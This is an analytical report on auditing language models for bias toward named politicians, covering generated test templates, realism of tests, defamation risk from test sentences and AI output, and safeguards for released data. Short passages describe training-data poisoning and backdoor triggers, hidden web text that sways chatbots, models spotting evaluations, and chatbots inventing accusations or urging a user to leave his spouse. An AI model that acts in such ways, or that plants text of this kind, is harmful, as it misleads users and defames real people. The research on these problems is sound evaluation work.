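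Individual answers can therefore be unstable while averages over many items stay in roughly the same order. The audit averages over about 1,000 templates per task, so an odd phrase in one template has little effect on a politician's score. Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that small changes in phrasing can shift the scores. Their four prompt versions do not test this, because they change the labels and worked examples but not the sentence itself.

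Averaging across templates does not remove the effect of a phrasing pattern that they all share. If GPT-5.1 usually signals criticism with "although" or "despite", every politician's score depends on how the tested model handles that construction. To detect this effect, the researchers could ask people to reword a sample of the templates without changing their content, then recalculate the scores. *Lost in Translation* used a similar check, in which Claude rewrote 100 test items but kept the words that distinguished the stereotyped version of each item from the other version. The resulting change in scores is a "noise floor", the amount by which two results can differ because of wording alone.

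### Whether a generated test favours its generator

A generated test can also favor the model that wrote it. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write a set of texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba, spoken mainly in Zambia. All three models translated each set into English, and the model that had written the set graded the translations. Each model ranked itself first, with an average place between 1.12 and 1.22 in its own rankings and between 1.46 and 1.78 in those of the other two.

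Much of this came from the grading. The researchers measured self-bias as the difference between a model's place in its own test and its average place in the other models' tests. When an independent program graded the translations, the models still gained between 0.09 and 0.24 of a place from having written the texts. When the models also graded the translations, they gained between 0.26 and 0.55 of a place.

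The advantage seems to come from repetition. Each model's texts resembled one another even on different topics, and each model translated its own recurring patterns better than other models did. The effect was smaller in languages the models handled well, so political sentences in English are probably less affected than stories in Bemba.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, found self-bias in tests of mathematics and language understanding too. They divided a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, which corrects for some tests being harder than others. This ratio was 0.103 higher on mathematics tests that the model had written itself than on a human-written one, and 0.058 higher for language understanding. They then estimated the separate effects of three possible causes:

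| Cause | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats its own wrong answers, which the test counts as right | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| It chooses subjects that it is good at | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| It understands its own style better | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The researchers had each model paraphrase human-written questions and then answer them, to measure the effect of style. The effect was small, which is mildly reassuring about GPT-5.1's rewriting of the human-written sentences in the audit. But the test measured how well a model answers questions in its own style, not whether rewriting makes two sets of sentences produce similar bias scores.

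Evidence from search engines suggests that generated tests distort systems' scores more than their ranking. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) examined a test collection with 51 queries written by people and 31 written by language models. Search systems generally scored higher on the generated queries, and systems based on GPT-4 did especially well when GPT-4 had written the queries or judged the results. The ranking of the systems still had a moderate to high correlation with the ranking from human queries and judgments. These results come from only one collection.

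One precaution is to write the test texts with one model and score them with a model from a different family. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for the artificial CVs used to audit hiring software in which a language model ranks candidates. Otherwise, an apparent bias might arise because the scoring model gives higher scores to text in its own style. The researchers, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, do not test how much this precaution helps.

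The 2026 audit already follows this advice, because GPT-5.1 wrote the templates and none of the sixteen tested models comes from OpenAI. If the audit included a GPT model, and GPT-5.1's sentences were unusually easy for that model to interpret, names would influence its answers less. It would then look fairer than the other models for a reason unrelated to its treatment of politicians. No study has measured this effect in a name-swap test.

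Even when the two models are separate, GPT-5.1's choice of situations and phrasing as the generator still affects the results. Yuan and colleagues deal with this by using several generators, which share topic ideas, paraphrase one another's questions and help correct one another's answers. The final test takes more questions from generators whose results agree with the combined test. Across their experiments, this raised the average correlation with human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833. For the audit, it would be enough to generate a few hundred templates with Claude and Gemini, insert the same politicians' names, and check whether the order and size of the scores stay the same.

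## Do test results predict behaviour in actual use?

Elbouanani and colleagues checked their 2026 audit against human-written sentences from research datasets. Researchers had already selected those sentences, cut them to length and given each one a target and a label. Agreement with them is encouraging, but finding out how a model will behave in a particular product requires a comparison with the text that the product receives.

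### A tool that sorts news articles

A newspaper group might use a language model to sort its articles by whether they are favourable, neutral or unfavourable to the politician they are mainly about. An editor could then check the weekly totals to see whether election coverage is balanced. This is close to the audit's sentiment task, but an audit template is one sentence, while an article may have forty, some critical and some not, and mention several politicians. The name could affect the model's rating less in an article because the model has more evidence, or more because the name keeps appearing alongside the person's party and past. Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which. Their human-written collections could not answer this, since those texts are short too.

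Newspapers also cover people very unevenly, whereas each of the audit's 984 politicians counts equally. The politicians from the right and far right averaged −0.052, or about −0.049 without Donald Trump, who scored −0.87. If 40% of a newspaper's articles about this group were about Trump, the average per article would be

0.40 × (−0.87) + 0.60 × (−0.049) = −0.377

This is about seven times the average per politician, although the model has not changed.

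Articles also mix true and false claims. One might report that a rival accused a minister of taking bribes, that the minister denied it and that a court dismissed the case. The tool has to separate the newspaper's attitude from the rival's. A template usually presents one set of events as fact, so it can't show whether a model is more likely to treat an accusation as proven when the name has bad associations.

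### Whether short tests predict longer writing

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, checked whether a common type of short bias test predicts what models do in longer texts. They studied gender and occupation, not named people. In the short test, they gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and added up the probabilities that the next word would be one of eleven male words, such as "he". They did the same for eleven female words. They used 40 occupations, half with mostly male workers and half with mostly female ones.

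They then gave models three longer tasks about the same occupations: a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a profile of an imaginary product user, and a paragraph for people learning English. Each model wrote at least 30 texts for each task and occupation, and the researchers classified each text as male or female by its pronouns.

For each occupation, let M and F be the male and female shares, and let S and A be the shares that match and contradict the occupation's majority gender. The three measures are averages over all the occupations:

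- neutrality = average of |M − F|
- skew = average of (M − F)
- stereotype = average of (S − A)

Seven models took both the short test and the longer ones. The researchers ranked them on each and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed:

| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
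| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. Of three sizes of Llama 2, the 13-billion-parameter version scored as the least biased on the short test. It also did so in three of the nine longer results, as many as expected by chance. Among all seven models, the one that scored as least biased on the short test did not do so in any of the nine longer results. Chance would produce a match about one time in seven, so no matches in nine is not clearly worse than chance.

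Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, since a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. The researchers also treated the lowest score as the least biased even when it was negative, so a model that wrote mostly about women could rank as the least biased on skew. The models are also old now. The study therefore doesn't prove that short tests are useless, but it provides no evidence that they work, and anyone who relies on one to choose a model needs that evidence.

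Results on the longer tasks were hardly better at predicting one another, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18. A longer, more lifelike test is still not a general measure of bias. A model that does well in bedtime stories may do badly in language exercises, and a good result for sorting news may be a poor guide to how a chatbot will behave.

Lum and colleagues examined whether the models that do better on one kind of test also do better on the other. The correlation check in the 2026 audit was for names within one model. An editor choosing between two models needs the comparison between models, which Elbouanani and colleagues did not make.

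### What balanced samples hide

The make-up of a test set can also change how much bias it shows. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, had a language model predict from census records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared two kinds of sample, each with 512 people. One had equal proportions of each demographic group and of high and low earners, and the other was random. Their simplest measure of unfairness, for sex, is

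SPD = |P(predicted high earner | woman) − P(predicted high earner | man)|

SPD was 138% higher on the random samples, averaged over eight methods meant to reduce bias and over tests for sex and race. Two other measures, which compare the model's error rates between groups, were 50% and 36% higher.

Much of the increase in SPD is expected, because more men than women in the data earned over $50,000. Even a perfectly accurate model would show a gap on the random sample and none on the balanced one. The other two measures compare people with the same actual income level, so they should not depend on the mix in this way. Part of their increase may be due to chance, since a random sample of 512 contains only about 20 women who earned over $50,000. Chance could easily move the model's success rate for these women by ten percentage points, and because the measures ignore the direction of a difference,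 such errors tend to make them larger. The study is good evidence that balancing a sample can hide differences that appear in the real population, but weaker evidence that models treat individuals worse in that population.

This applies to politicians only by analogy, because census records are not news. The 2026 audit balanced its politicians by alignment and its sentences by label, which is a sensible way to isolate the effect of a name but not to estimate how many articles a tool will mislabel. If one politician's name causes a model to label 10% of neutral texts "negative" and has no effect on other texts, it will cause errors in 3.3% of texts in a test where a third are neutral, but in 8% of articles in a newspaper where 80% are neutral. If most of the coverage were openly hostile, the figure could be lower than in the test.

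In a natural sample, the tool may mark more articles about one party as unfavourable because the coverage really was more critical. The newspaper would need people to label a sample of the articles before it could say how much of the difference came from the model.

### Replaying real chats

The most direct way to make a test realistic is to start with what users actually write. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study done at OpenAI, used 1.1 million English messages from paying ChatGPT users, along with messages from public collections. The study is about users' names, not public figures, and its models are out of date, but its method is still useful.

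The researchers took the first message of a chat and generated new answers as if the user had a different first name, such as Ashley or Anthony. A judge model then compared pairs of answers and assessed whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. The judge was not told which answer belonged to which name, because an earlier version that had this information labelled almost any difference a stereotype.

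Answers also vary by chance. One user asked for "5 simple projects for ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If men and women both got each interpretation half the time, a quarter of the pairs would fit the stereotype and a quarter would fit its reverse. The researchers therefore calculated a net rate:

net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that fit its reverse

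In this example the net rate would be zero. ChatGPT's actual answers to this request varied with the name, but the difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some".

For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% across a random sample of chats. It was higher for open-ended tasks, and for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, it exceeded 2% when users asked for a story. Staab and colleagues cite this finding but note that other research found more bias in particular domains. Their own study cannot give such a rate because it used selected questions.

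Eloundou and colleagues also compared real chats with the artificial prompts common in fairness research, which ask a model to decide on things like loans and housing. They mixed 18,900 of each and had a simple program sort them into two clusters by content. The clusters matched the two sources 99.7% of the time. The researchers conclude that bias in one kind of task does not necessarily carry over to the other. People rarely ask a chatbot to rule on somebody's loan, so even well-written artificial prompts could be this easy to separate from real chats.

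Repeating this study with politicians would be harder. A user's name is stored outside the message, so researchers can pair any name with any chat. Swapping a politician's name changes the message itself, which may then make no sense, for example if it asks why a minister resigned and the new name belongs to a minister who is still in office. Most real chats are also private, so only the company that runs the chatbot can draw a proper sample.

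### Politicians' own posts

Politicians' public posts are easier to obtain. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) uses them in a test called WorldPOLL. The researchers collected 108,125 posts from X by 216 politicians in 27 countries and removed reposts, greetings and posts with links or mentions of other users. A language model then filtered out posts it considered uncontroversial, which left 30,226. The researchers machine-translated posts in other languages. For each of 23 countries, they kept 100 varied posts from the governing side and 100 from the opposition, 4,600 in total.

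These are real posts, but the sample differs from what a model would be given on X. The filters removed most of the posts, and the equal quotas again don't reflect how much more some politicians post than others.

Each model answered five multiple-choice questions about its position on a post, then wrote a reply to the politician and a comment for sharing the post. The researchers counted a position only if it was reasonably consistent across these formats. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna supported 4% of posts from Russia's governing side and opposed 17%, while it supported 42% of posts from the Russian opposition and opposed 2%. Most models were also more favourable to posts by American Democrats than to those by Republicans.

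None of this measures the effect of a name, because the two sides' posts say different things. The Spanish experiment by Yeste and colleagues put different leaders' names on the same real posts, which is closer to what a name-swap test needs.

WorldPOLL is more useful for comparing forms of response. The researchers tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 cases, and its multiple-choice answers were consistent enough to use in 1,460. The model's reply took the same position in only 873 of these, or 60%. All three formats agreed in 714. Mistakes by the judge model that classified the written responses seem to explain few of the mismatches. When annotators examined 30 of them, they found 3 wrong labels but 22 responses that expressed agreement or disagreement only weakly. A model's choice of label is therefore a poor guide to what it will write about the same post, and both large studies of politicians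 by Elbouanani and colleagues rely on labels.

### What people ask chatbots about politics

A realistic test of how chatbots describe politicians should reflect how often people ask about politicians and in what words. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified 167,382 political conversations in three public collections of chats, 3.9% of the total. The share was 3.3% in WildChat and 3.9% in LMSYS, but 18.7% in ShareChat, which consists of conversations users chose to make public. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar share, 3.5%, among 42,300 WildChat conversations from the United States, after excluding casual mentions of politics.

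The share is much lower for Claude. According to Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, politics accounts for about half a percent of American conversations, close to the share for home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The political share rose by about 20% in states that held primary elections in May, so a sample from a month without elections would miss some of the use that matters most.

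Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* estimates that in August 2026 people sent chatbots roughly 650,000 prompts a week about Republicans or Democrats, and 40,000 about the midterm elections. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports that a Democratic-aligned public relations firm commissioned the research from Evertune, an AI-marketing platform. Both companies have an interest in campaigns taking chatbots seriously.

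Surveys and reporting suggest that only some people use chatbots for politics, but that this use can affect how they vote. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 American adults, about 56% said they never used chatbots to learn about politics, and about 63% were uncomfortable with using one to help choose a candidate. Some voters do use chatbots to help them choose, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026).

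Less is known about how users word their questions. States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google AI on questions that voters routinely ask. Most of the subjects were practical, such as registration, voting locations and election dates, but it also covered candidates. Chalkidis collected 1,313 real messages on six political issues and conflicts from public chat logs. About 70% were neutrally worded. Roughly half asked for an opinion or a prediction, a third asked for information, and the rest wanted help with writing. Chalkidis warns that these proportions may not match real traffic. Very few of the messages could be split neatly into a reusable frame and a replaceable topic, which suggests that many real questions about politicians could not be reused with a different name either.

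A test of named people needs figures for each politician, and researchers could get them from the same chats. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* has a category for parties, politicians and officeholders, and the classifier in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* recorded which political entities each conversation named. Test designers could count those names and collect the messages around them to learn how often each politician comes up and in what words. But chat collections cannot help the newspaper group, because its software sends articles directly to the model and only the group can sample those articles.

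### Whether models recognise a test

A model might also answer differently because a prompt looks like a test. Chalkidis cites earlier research in which leading models could tell evaluations from real use with some reliability. When Chalkidis had people rank prompts by how realistic they looked, prompts that inserted a topic into a fixed template came first 14.5 percentage points less often than the top-rated kind. When models did the ranking, the gap was 29.5 points, and the models agreed with one another much more than the people did. The template prompts were therefore easier for models to spot than for people.

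The study did not test whether models answer differently when they recognise a prompt as a test, and the differences it found between slotted and generated prompts can be explained more simply by their wording. When GPT-5.4 mini received neutral requests for information about climate change, its average position on a scale from −2 to +2 was −1.63 with slotted prompts and −0.39 with generated ones. The slotted phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response" can be read as assuming that the problem is serious, and the model's answers seem to reflect that assumption.

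Models recognising that they are being tested is probably a smaller problem for sentence classification than for chat. A real sorting tool also sends the model instructions, a list of labels and a text, so a test looks much like normal use. If a model did detect a fairness test, it would presumably treat the names more alike, and the test would understate its bias. Researchers could check this by presenting the same sentences and names once as a bare exercise and once inside a realistic news feed, with a date and a byline, and comparing the effect of the names in each setting.

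### How to judge a generated test set

To decide whether generated templates are good enough to test its tool, the newspaper group could first write down exactly how it will use the tool: complete English articles, one main politician per article, three labels and weekly totals by party. A test set that works for this use may not work for any other.

It would then draw a random sample of articles from a whole year, so that one scandal doesn't dominate, and have two people label each article's attitude to its main politician. Comparing the sample with the templates might give figures like these, which are invented:

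| | Real articles | Generated templates |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length | 620 words | 24 words |
| About alleged misconduct | 9% | 25% |
| Neutral towards the politician | 70% | 33% |
| About the ten most-covered politicians | 58% | 1% |

The group can correct for some of these differences by giving more weight to neutral templates and to frequently covered politicians. Weighting cannot correct for the difference in length, so the group would also have to generate full articles.

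Next, the group would test whether readers or a classifier can tell real texts from generated ones. A classifier trained on half of the texts and tested on the other half would be right about 50% of the time if it could not tell them apart. A score of 95% would not disqualify the generated texts, but the group should find out which differences make them recognisable. If the only difference is length, comparing just the opening paragraphs would remove it. If it is a habit such as putting "despite" before every criticism, the group should rewrite the texts.

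The most important step is to compare the bias itself in real articles and generated texts. The group would select real articles in which another politician could plausibly appear, swap the names and details such as party and office, and run the tool on the original and altered versions. Suppose 400 articles are suitable, and the order of the politicians is nearly the same for the articles as for the generated texts. Replacing one particular name with another changes the label on 8 of the articles, or 2%, but on 6% of the generated texts. The margin of error for the 2% is about 1.4 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The generated texts would then be a good way to find which names need attention, but they would exaggerate the number of mislabelled articles about threefold.

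Finally, the group would report where the two sets differ. If 5 of the 8 changed labels came from 50 court reports, the rate would be 10% for court reports and less than 1% for everything else, so an editor should have a person check the court reports. The group should also state how many articles it left out because no other name would fit, since neither result applies to them.

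## How the sentences and scores can harm the people named

The misconduct task in the 2026 audit by Elbouanani and colleagues has 1,050 templates, each filled in turn with the names of 984 politicians. That makes 1,033,200 English sentences attributing an ethical lapse to a real person, or about 3.1 million with the Russian and Chinese versions. GPT-5.1 wrote them without regard to whether they were true, though some may happen to be.

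The other tasks add more criticism. Each label within a task has the same number of templates, so the favourable and unfavourable ones are easy to count:

| Task | Favourable | Neutral | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy intent | 350 | 0 | 700 |
| Ethical misconduct | 0 | 0 | 1,050 |
| Leadership | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Sentiment | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| Total | 1,200 | 350 | 2,600 |

This counts "populism" as unfavourable. Every politician therefore appears in more than twice as many unfavourable sentences as favourable ones.

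The risk to the politicians depends partly on what the researchers release. Elbouanani and colleagues write that the full code, "generated data points" and templates are available on GitHub, a site for sharing software. They do not explain whether the data points are completed sentences or only the models' scores. Even if they are only scores, anyone with the templates and the list of names can produce the sentences with a few lines of code. But search engines and the software that collects training data copy only existing text, so they can pick up the completed sentences only if someone has published them.

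### Sentences read without their context

Requiring a journalistic tone and banning real places and events makes sense for a test, but a sentence that follows these rules would also make an effective smear. It sounds like reporting and contains no date, place or company that a reader could check. A politician can disprove a claim about a meeting on a certain day, but can hardly disprove "undisclosed business ties" with unnamed firms. The worst sentences in the 2025 study are safer in this respect because nobody would believe them, such as one that has Jacinda Ardern advising on relations with Hitler.

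Websites that host datasets often display the first few rows, and a screenshot of one row may leave out the file's title and description. This harm is possible, though no name-swap test is known to have caused it so far. An incident at Google in 2025 showed how easily material meant for specialists reaches other people.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained that Google's model Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape. The links it cited did not support the story. Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying models, and said it had built Gemma for developers and never intended it to answer the public's factual questions. Developers could still use the model through Google's programming interface, and people who had downloaded it kept their copies. Researchers who release a dataset can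 likewise state who it is for, but they cannot control who opens it or recall the copies.

Test sentences can also leave a laboratory without being published. The 2026 audit used only models with openly available weights, which researchers can run on their own computers. The 2025 study included OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which meant sending the company about 3.6 million prompts containing politicians' names. OpenAI does not train on such data by default, so the risk is small, but it depends on a company policy that the researchers do not control.

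### Text that later models learn from

Developers train language models on text from the web, so released test sentences could affect what later models write about the same people. This might happen just because a name often appears near words such as "undisclosed" and "investigation", even if the model never repeats a sentence word for word.

The Taiwanese outlet 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026) recounts a case that suggests how this could happen. Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, said in 2023 that ChatGPT had falsely described him as convicted and jailed over a bribery scandal that he had exposed. His lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the error, but he never sued. The model had probably learned to associate Hood's name with the scandal from accurate reports, but got his role wrong.

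What happened to Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, is closer to the harm an audit might cause. In February 2023 he published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. The story was widely reported, and Microsoft restricted the chatbot. Roose wrote in 2024 that chatbots from other companies had since become hostile to him. Meta's Llama 3 produced a long rant that ended "I hate Kevin Roose". The likely cause is that the models were trained on articles about the episode, although nobody has tested this. If so, text about how one model treated a person changed how other models described him, and a published table of the politicians whom models treat worst could do the same.

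Roose then hid flattering statements about himself on his own website, in white text that visitors would not notice. Some chatbots began to describe him more favorably, though he could not be sure the hidden text was the reason. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a planted sentence can change their answers without any new training.

Experiments in which researchers planted text on purpose provide firmer evidence. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) describes models trained from scratch on data that included 0.1% text written to mislead them. Some of this text favoured one product or one false fact over another, and the models still showed that preference after the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

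The audit's sentences would be a far smaller share of any training set. The published misconduct example has 16 words, so a million such sentences come to about 17 million words, or roughly 0.00015% of the 15 trillion word units on which Meta trained Llama 3. But the share may be the wrong measure. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, whether it had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. That result doesn't directly apply here, because teaching a model to respond to a rare phrase differs from changing what it associates with a well-known name.

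The amount of other text about each person probably matters more. A million articles mention Donald Trump, so another 1,050 sentences would make no difference to what a model learns about him. For Piotr Grzymowicz, the former mayor of Olsztyn, 17,000 words of invented misconduct could be a sizeable part of all the English text about him. Little-known people are therefore at greatest risk, and the audit also provides the least information about them.

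Developers usually remove near-duplicates from training data, which would help because 984 copies of a sentence that differ only in the name are easy to spot. However, the filters often compare whole documents, so they could miss a few sentences that somebody reused in a blog post or another dataset.

### Scores that readers take as verdicts

A score can damage a reputation even if nobody sees the sentences behind it. A table in the 2026 paper lists the politicians, countries and companies with the highest and lowest scores under "Most Positive" and "Most Negative". Trump is at the top of the "Most Negative" column with −0.87. The figure means that his name lowered the models' answers more than any other politician's name did. It doesn't measure whether he behaved badly, but someone who sees only the table could easily read it as an AI system's ranking of good and bad politicians.

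Elbouanani and colleagues foresaw this and wrote in the caption to their world map that the scores "describe model tendencies, not properties of the entities". But the table, which is the part of a paper people are most likely to copy, has no such note.

The misreading may not hurt everyone on the list. Trump's supporters could cite his score of −0.87 as proof that AI systems are unfair to him. That reading is closer to what the audit measured, though the score does not establish that the models were wrong. A less famous person, such as the Georgia legislator Viola Davis, has fewer defenders, and the models' responses may not be about her.

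Prabhakaran and colleagues avoided most of this problem in 2019 by obscuring the names in their chart. This barely weakened their argument that names change a model's scores, because readers can see the effect from unlabelled points.

The 2026 team argue for openness so that others can reproduce the audit, adapt it to new tasks and repeat it as models and politics change. They write that "hiding these systemic failures only ensures that they remain undetected and unaddressed". These are strong reasons to publish the gap between left and right, but weaker reasons to print the names, since a developer can correct a general bias without knowing who ranked last.

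A better argument for publishing names, which the researchers do not make, is that names let outsiders find mistakes. If the paper had called Viola Davis "politician 412", no reader could have noticed the confusion over her. Nor could readers have noticed that the worked example may have lowered Marine Le Pen's score in the 2025 study. Anyone who hides the names has to do this checking before publication.

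### What defamation law requires

Defamation is a false statement of fact about someone, communicated to at least one other person, that harms their reputation. In the United States, the person suing must also show fault. A private person may only need to show carelessness, but a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true.

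Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia over ChatGPT's output and lost in May 2025, in the first prominent American ruling on a chatbot. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT produced a false summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that this was untrue and, as the ABA Journal notes, never published it.

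In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Goldman sets out the court's three separate grounds. First, the court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up and had seen repeated warnings. Second, Walters had not shown fault, even by the lower standard of negligence. He had argued that releasing a system known to invent things was negligent, but the court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it was. Third, Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damage.

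These facts were unusually favourable to OpenAI. *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) suggests that warnings may count for less as people come to trust AI systems more. A claim would be harder for OpenAI to defend if many readers had believed the statement.

Robby Starbuck's case against Google may become that test. Starbuck, a conservative activist, has campaigned against companies such as Walmart and Harley-Davidson, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). He earlier sued Meta over its chatbot and settled. His claim against Google lists 22 statements from August to October 2025, including false reports of sexual assault accusations and criminal convictions. Google does not argue that any of them is true.

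On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage a Delaware court accepts the claimant's factual allegations and asks whether success is possible rather than probable. Starbuck alleges that a response he got from Google's AI put the number of users who had received its false statements about him at 2,843,917. Google replied that he could not claim the system habitually gives false information and then rely on its output. Under this standard, Adams held that the figure might still be right and that Starbuck could try to prove it later.

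Starbuck's case differs from Walters's mainly on fault. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI expected the error. Starbuck says that he complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, and that Google's lawyers received two letters from him before any of the 22 statements appeared. If the letters identified the same falsehoods and the people responsible did nothing, that could be evidence of actual malice. He will eventually have to prove actual malice by "clear and convincing" evidence and show that particular people at Google had the necessary knowledge. Adams did not consider Google's warnings to users, because the court had no record of their wording or of who saw them. Google had also assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so the ruling did not decide that question. The ruling was still the latest development in the review of such disputes that 報新聞 published in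 November.

A German court went further in 2026, when the Munich Regional Court issued a temporary injunction over Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that the summaries had linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other companies. None of the linked pages made that connection, so the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements rather than a list of other people's. It also rejected the argument that users could check the sources themselves. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google had announced an appeal, so a higher court may disagree.

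In another case involving the same Google feature, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says that an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. The company puts its losses in 2024 at $24.7 million. In January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to state court because Google had missed a deadline for moving it. Neither court had ruled on the defamation claim by mid-November, as far as 報新聞 could establish.

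### How a research dataset differs

All these disputes are about text that a company's product showed to its users. No court in these cases considered a research dataset, which has a different purpose and different readers. The analysis below therefore applies general legal principles, mostly American ones.

The researchers' best defence is that nobody reads a test sentence as a claim. According to a commentary from the think tank AEI, the preacher Jerry Falwell lost a libel claim over an obscene parody in *Hustler* magazine because no reasonable reader would have taken it as fact. Readers are hardly more likely to believe a row in a file that repeats 1,050 accusations for each of 984 people. This defence is stronger than OpenAI's was, because Riehl had asked a factual question and received what looked like an answer, whereas someone who opens a dataset of test sentences has been told what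 they are.

On fault, however, the researchers are in a worse position than OpenAI. The court found no evidence that anyone there knew ChatGPT would produce a false statement about Walters, whereas researchers who fill in the templates know they have no grounds for any of the accusations. The actual malice rule usually makes it hard for politicians to sue, but it would give the researchers little protection if a court decided that readers could take a sentence as fact. They also could not argue that they merely passed on what others wrote, because the generator wrote the sentences on their instructions.

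Almost everything therefore depends on whether the explanation stays with the sentence. If a stranger copies one row and posts it as news, the stranger is the more obvious person to sue, but that helps the politician little if the post is anonymous. Starbuck's case also suggests that researchers should take complaints seriously. A team that learned its sentences were circulating as fact and left the file online unchanged would find it harder to claim it had acted responsibly.

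A claimant would also need to show harm. In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation, and Tedone points out that this is difficult to establish when few people saw the statement or those who saw it did not believe it. A dataset that a few hundred specialists download would probably not meet this requirement, because so few people would see it.

Publishing the scores carries less legal risk than publishing the sentences. The statement that Trump's average score across sixteen models was −0.87 is about the models, and it is true if the researchers calculated it correctly. A newspaper that reported it as "AI finds Trump corrupt" would be making its own claim. The law offers the least help against perhaps the most likely misreading, that the score is a finding about Trump, so the researchers have to prevent it through how they present the results.

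### Safeguards for the sentences

The easiest precaution is to publish the templates in one file and the names in another. The accusations then refer only to X, so a search engine or a collector of training data finds no sentence about a real person. Other researchers can still rebuild the whole test. This takes almost no effort, so there is little excuse for omitting it, but it does not stop somebody from deliberately combining the files, and it does nothing about published scores.

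Removing names does not work for tests in which the model writes about a person, because descriptions like those that Buyl's team and Rozado collected would still show who they are about. Those descriptions may also contain false statements that the researchers never noticed, because neither study checked every fact. Researchers who release such texts could at least attach a warning to each one instead of one notice at the top of the collection.

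Invented names would protect politicians completely, but they remove most of what the test is meant to measure. CEA-List's *Analyzing and reducing political bias in large language models*, a summary from the laboratory behind both studies, presents them as a way to reduce bias, and the measured bias did fall when they were used. They are suitable for a control group but cannot replace the real names. They can also cause harm, because a plausible name usually belongs to somebody, as "Boris Gromov" did. A private person who shares an invented politician's name would have even less reason than a public figure to expect an accusation. Using X in place of a name is safer for examples in papers and talks.

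Another option is a canary string, a long random code that researchers put in a file so that developers can recognise the file and leave it out of training. If a later model can complete the code, it has probably seen the file. Adding the code doesn't change the test's results and helps protect them, because a model that has learned the templates and their labels can no longer be tested fairly. But the code works only if developers look for it and it stays with the text. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, had one in its files, yet OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had entered GPT-4's training data by accident. It also helps to put the files in a password-protected archive, which automated collectors generally can't open but which takes other researchers only a minute to open.

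Restricted access goes further by making people apply for the data and agree not to republish it. This best protects people when the texts cannot be separated from them, but it lets the team that ran the audit, or its university, decide who may check the work, and journalists and small organisations may not qualify. The politicians themselves should be able to see everything filed under their own names. For ordinary templates with X in them, these restrictions would protect almost nobody and make errors harder to find.

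### Safeguards for the scores

Researchers can avoid most misreadings of individual scores by reporting only group averages. This would not change the 2026 audit's main findings about politicians, the gaps between left and right and between women and men. Averages would not show that a few people receive far stronger treatment than their colleagues, but a chart of the spread of scores without names could.

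Averages protect people only when the groups are large. The audit has 14 far-right women, so dividing them by country could leave an "average" that belongs to one person. Two overlapping averages can also reveal an individual's score. If a group of n people has an average of A, and the average is B without one of them, the missing person's score is

score = n × A − (n − 1) × B

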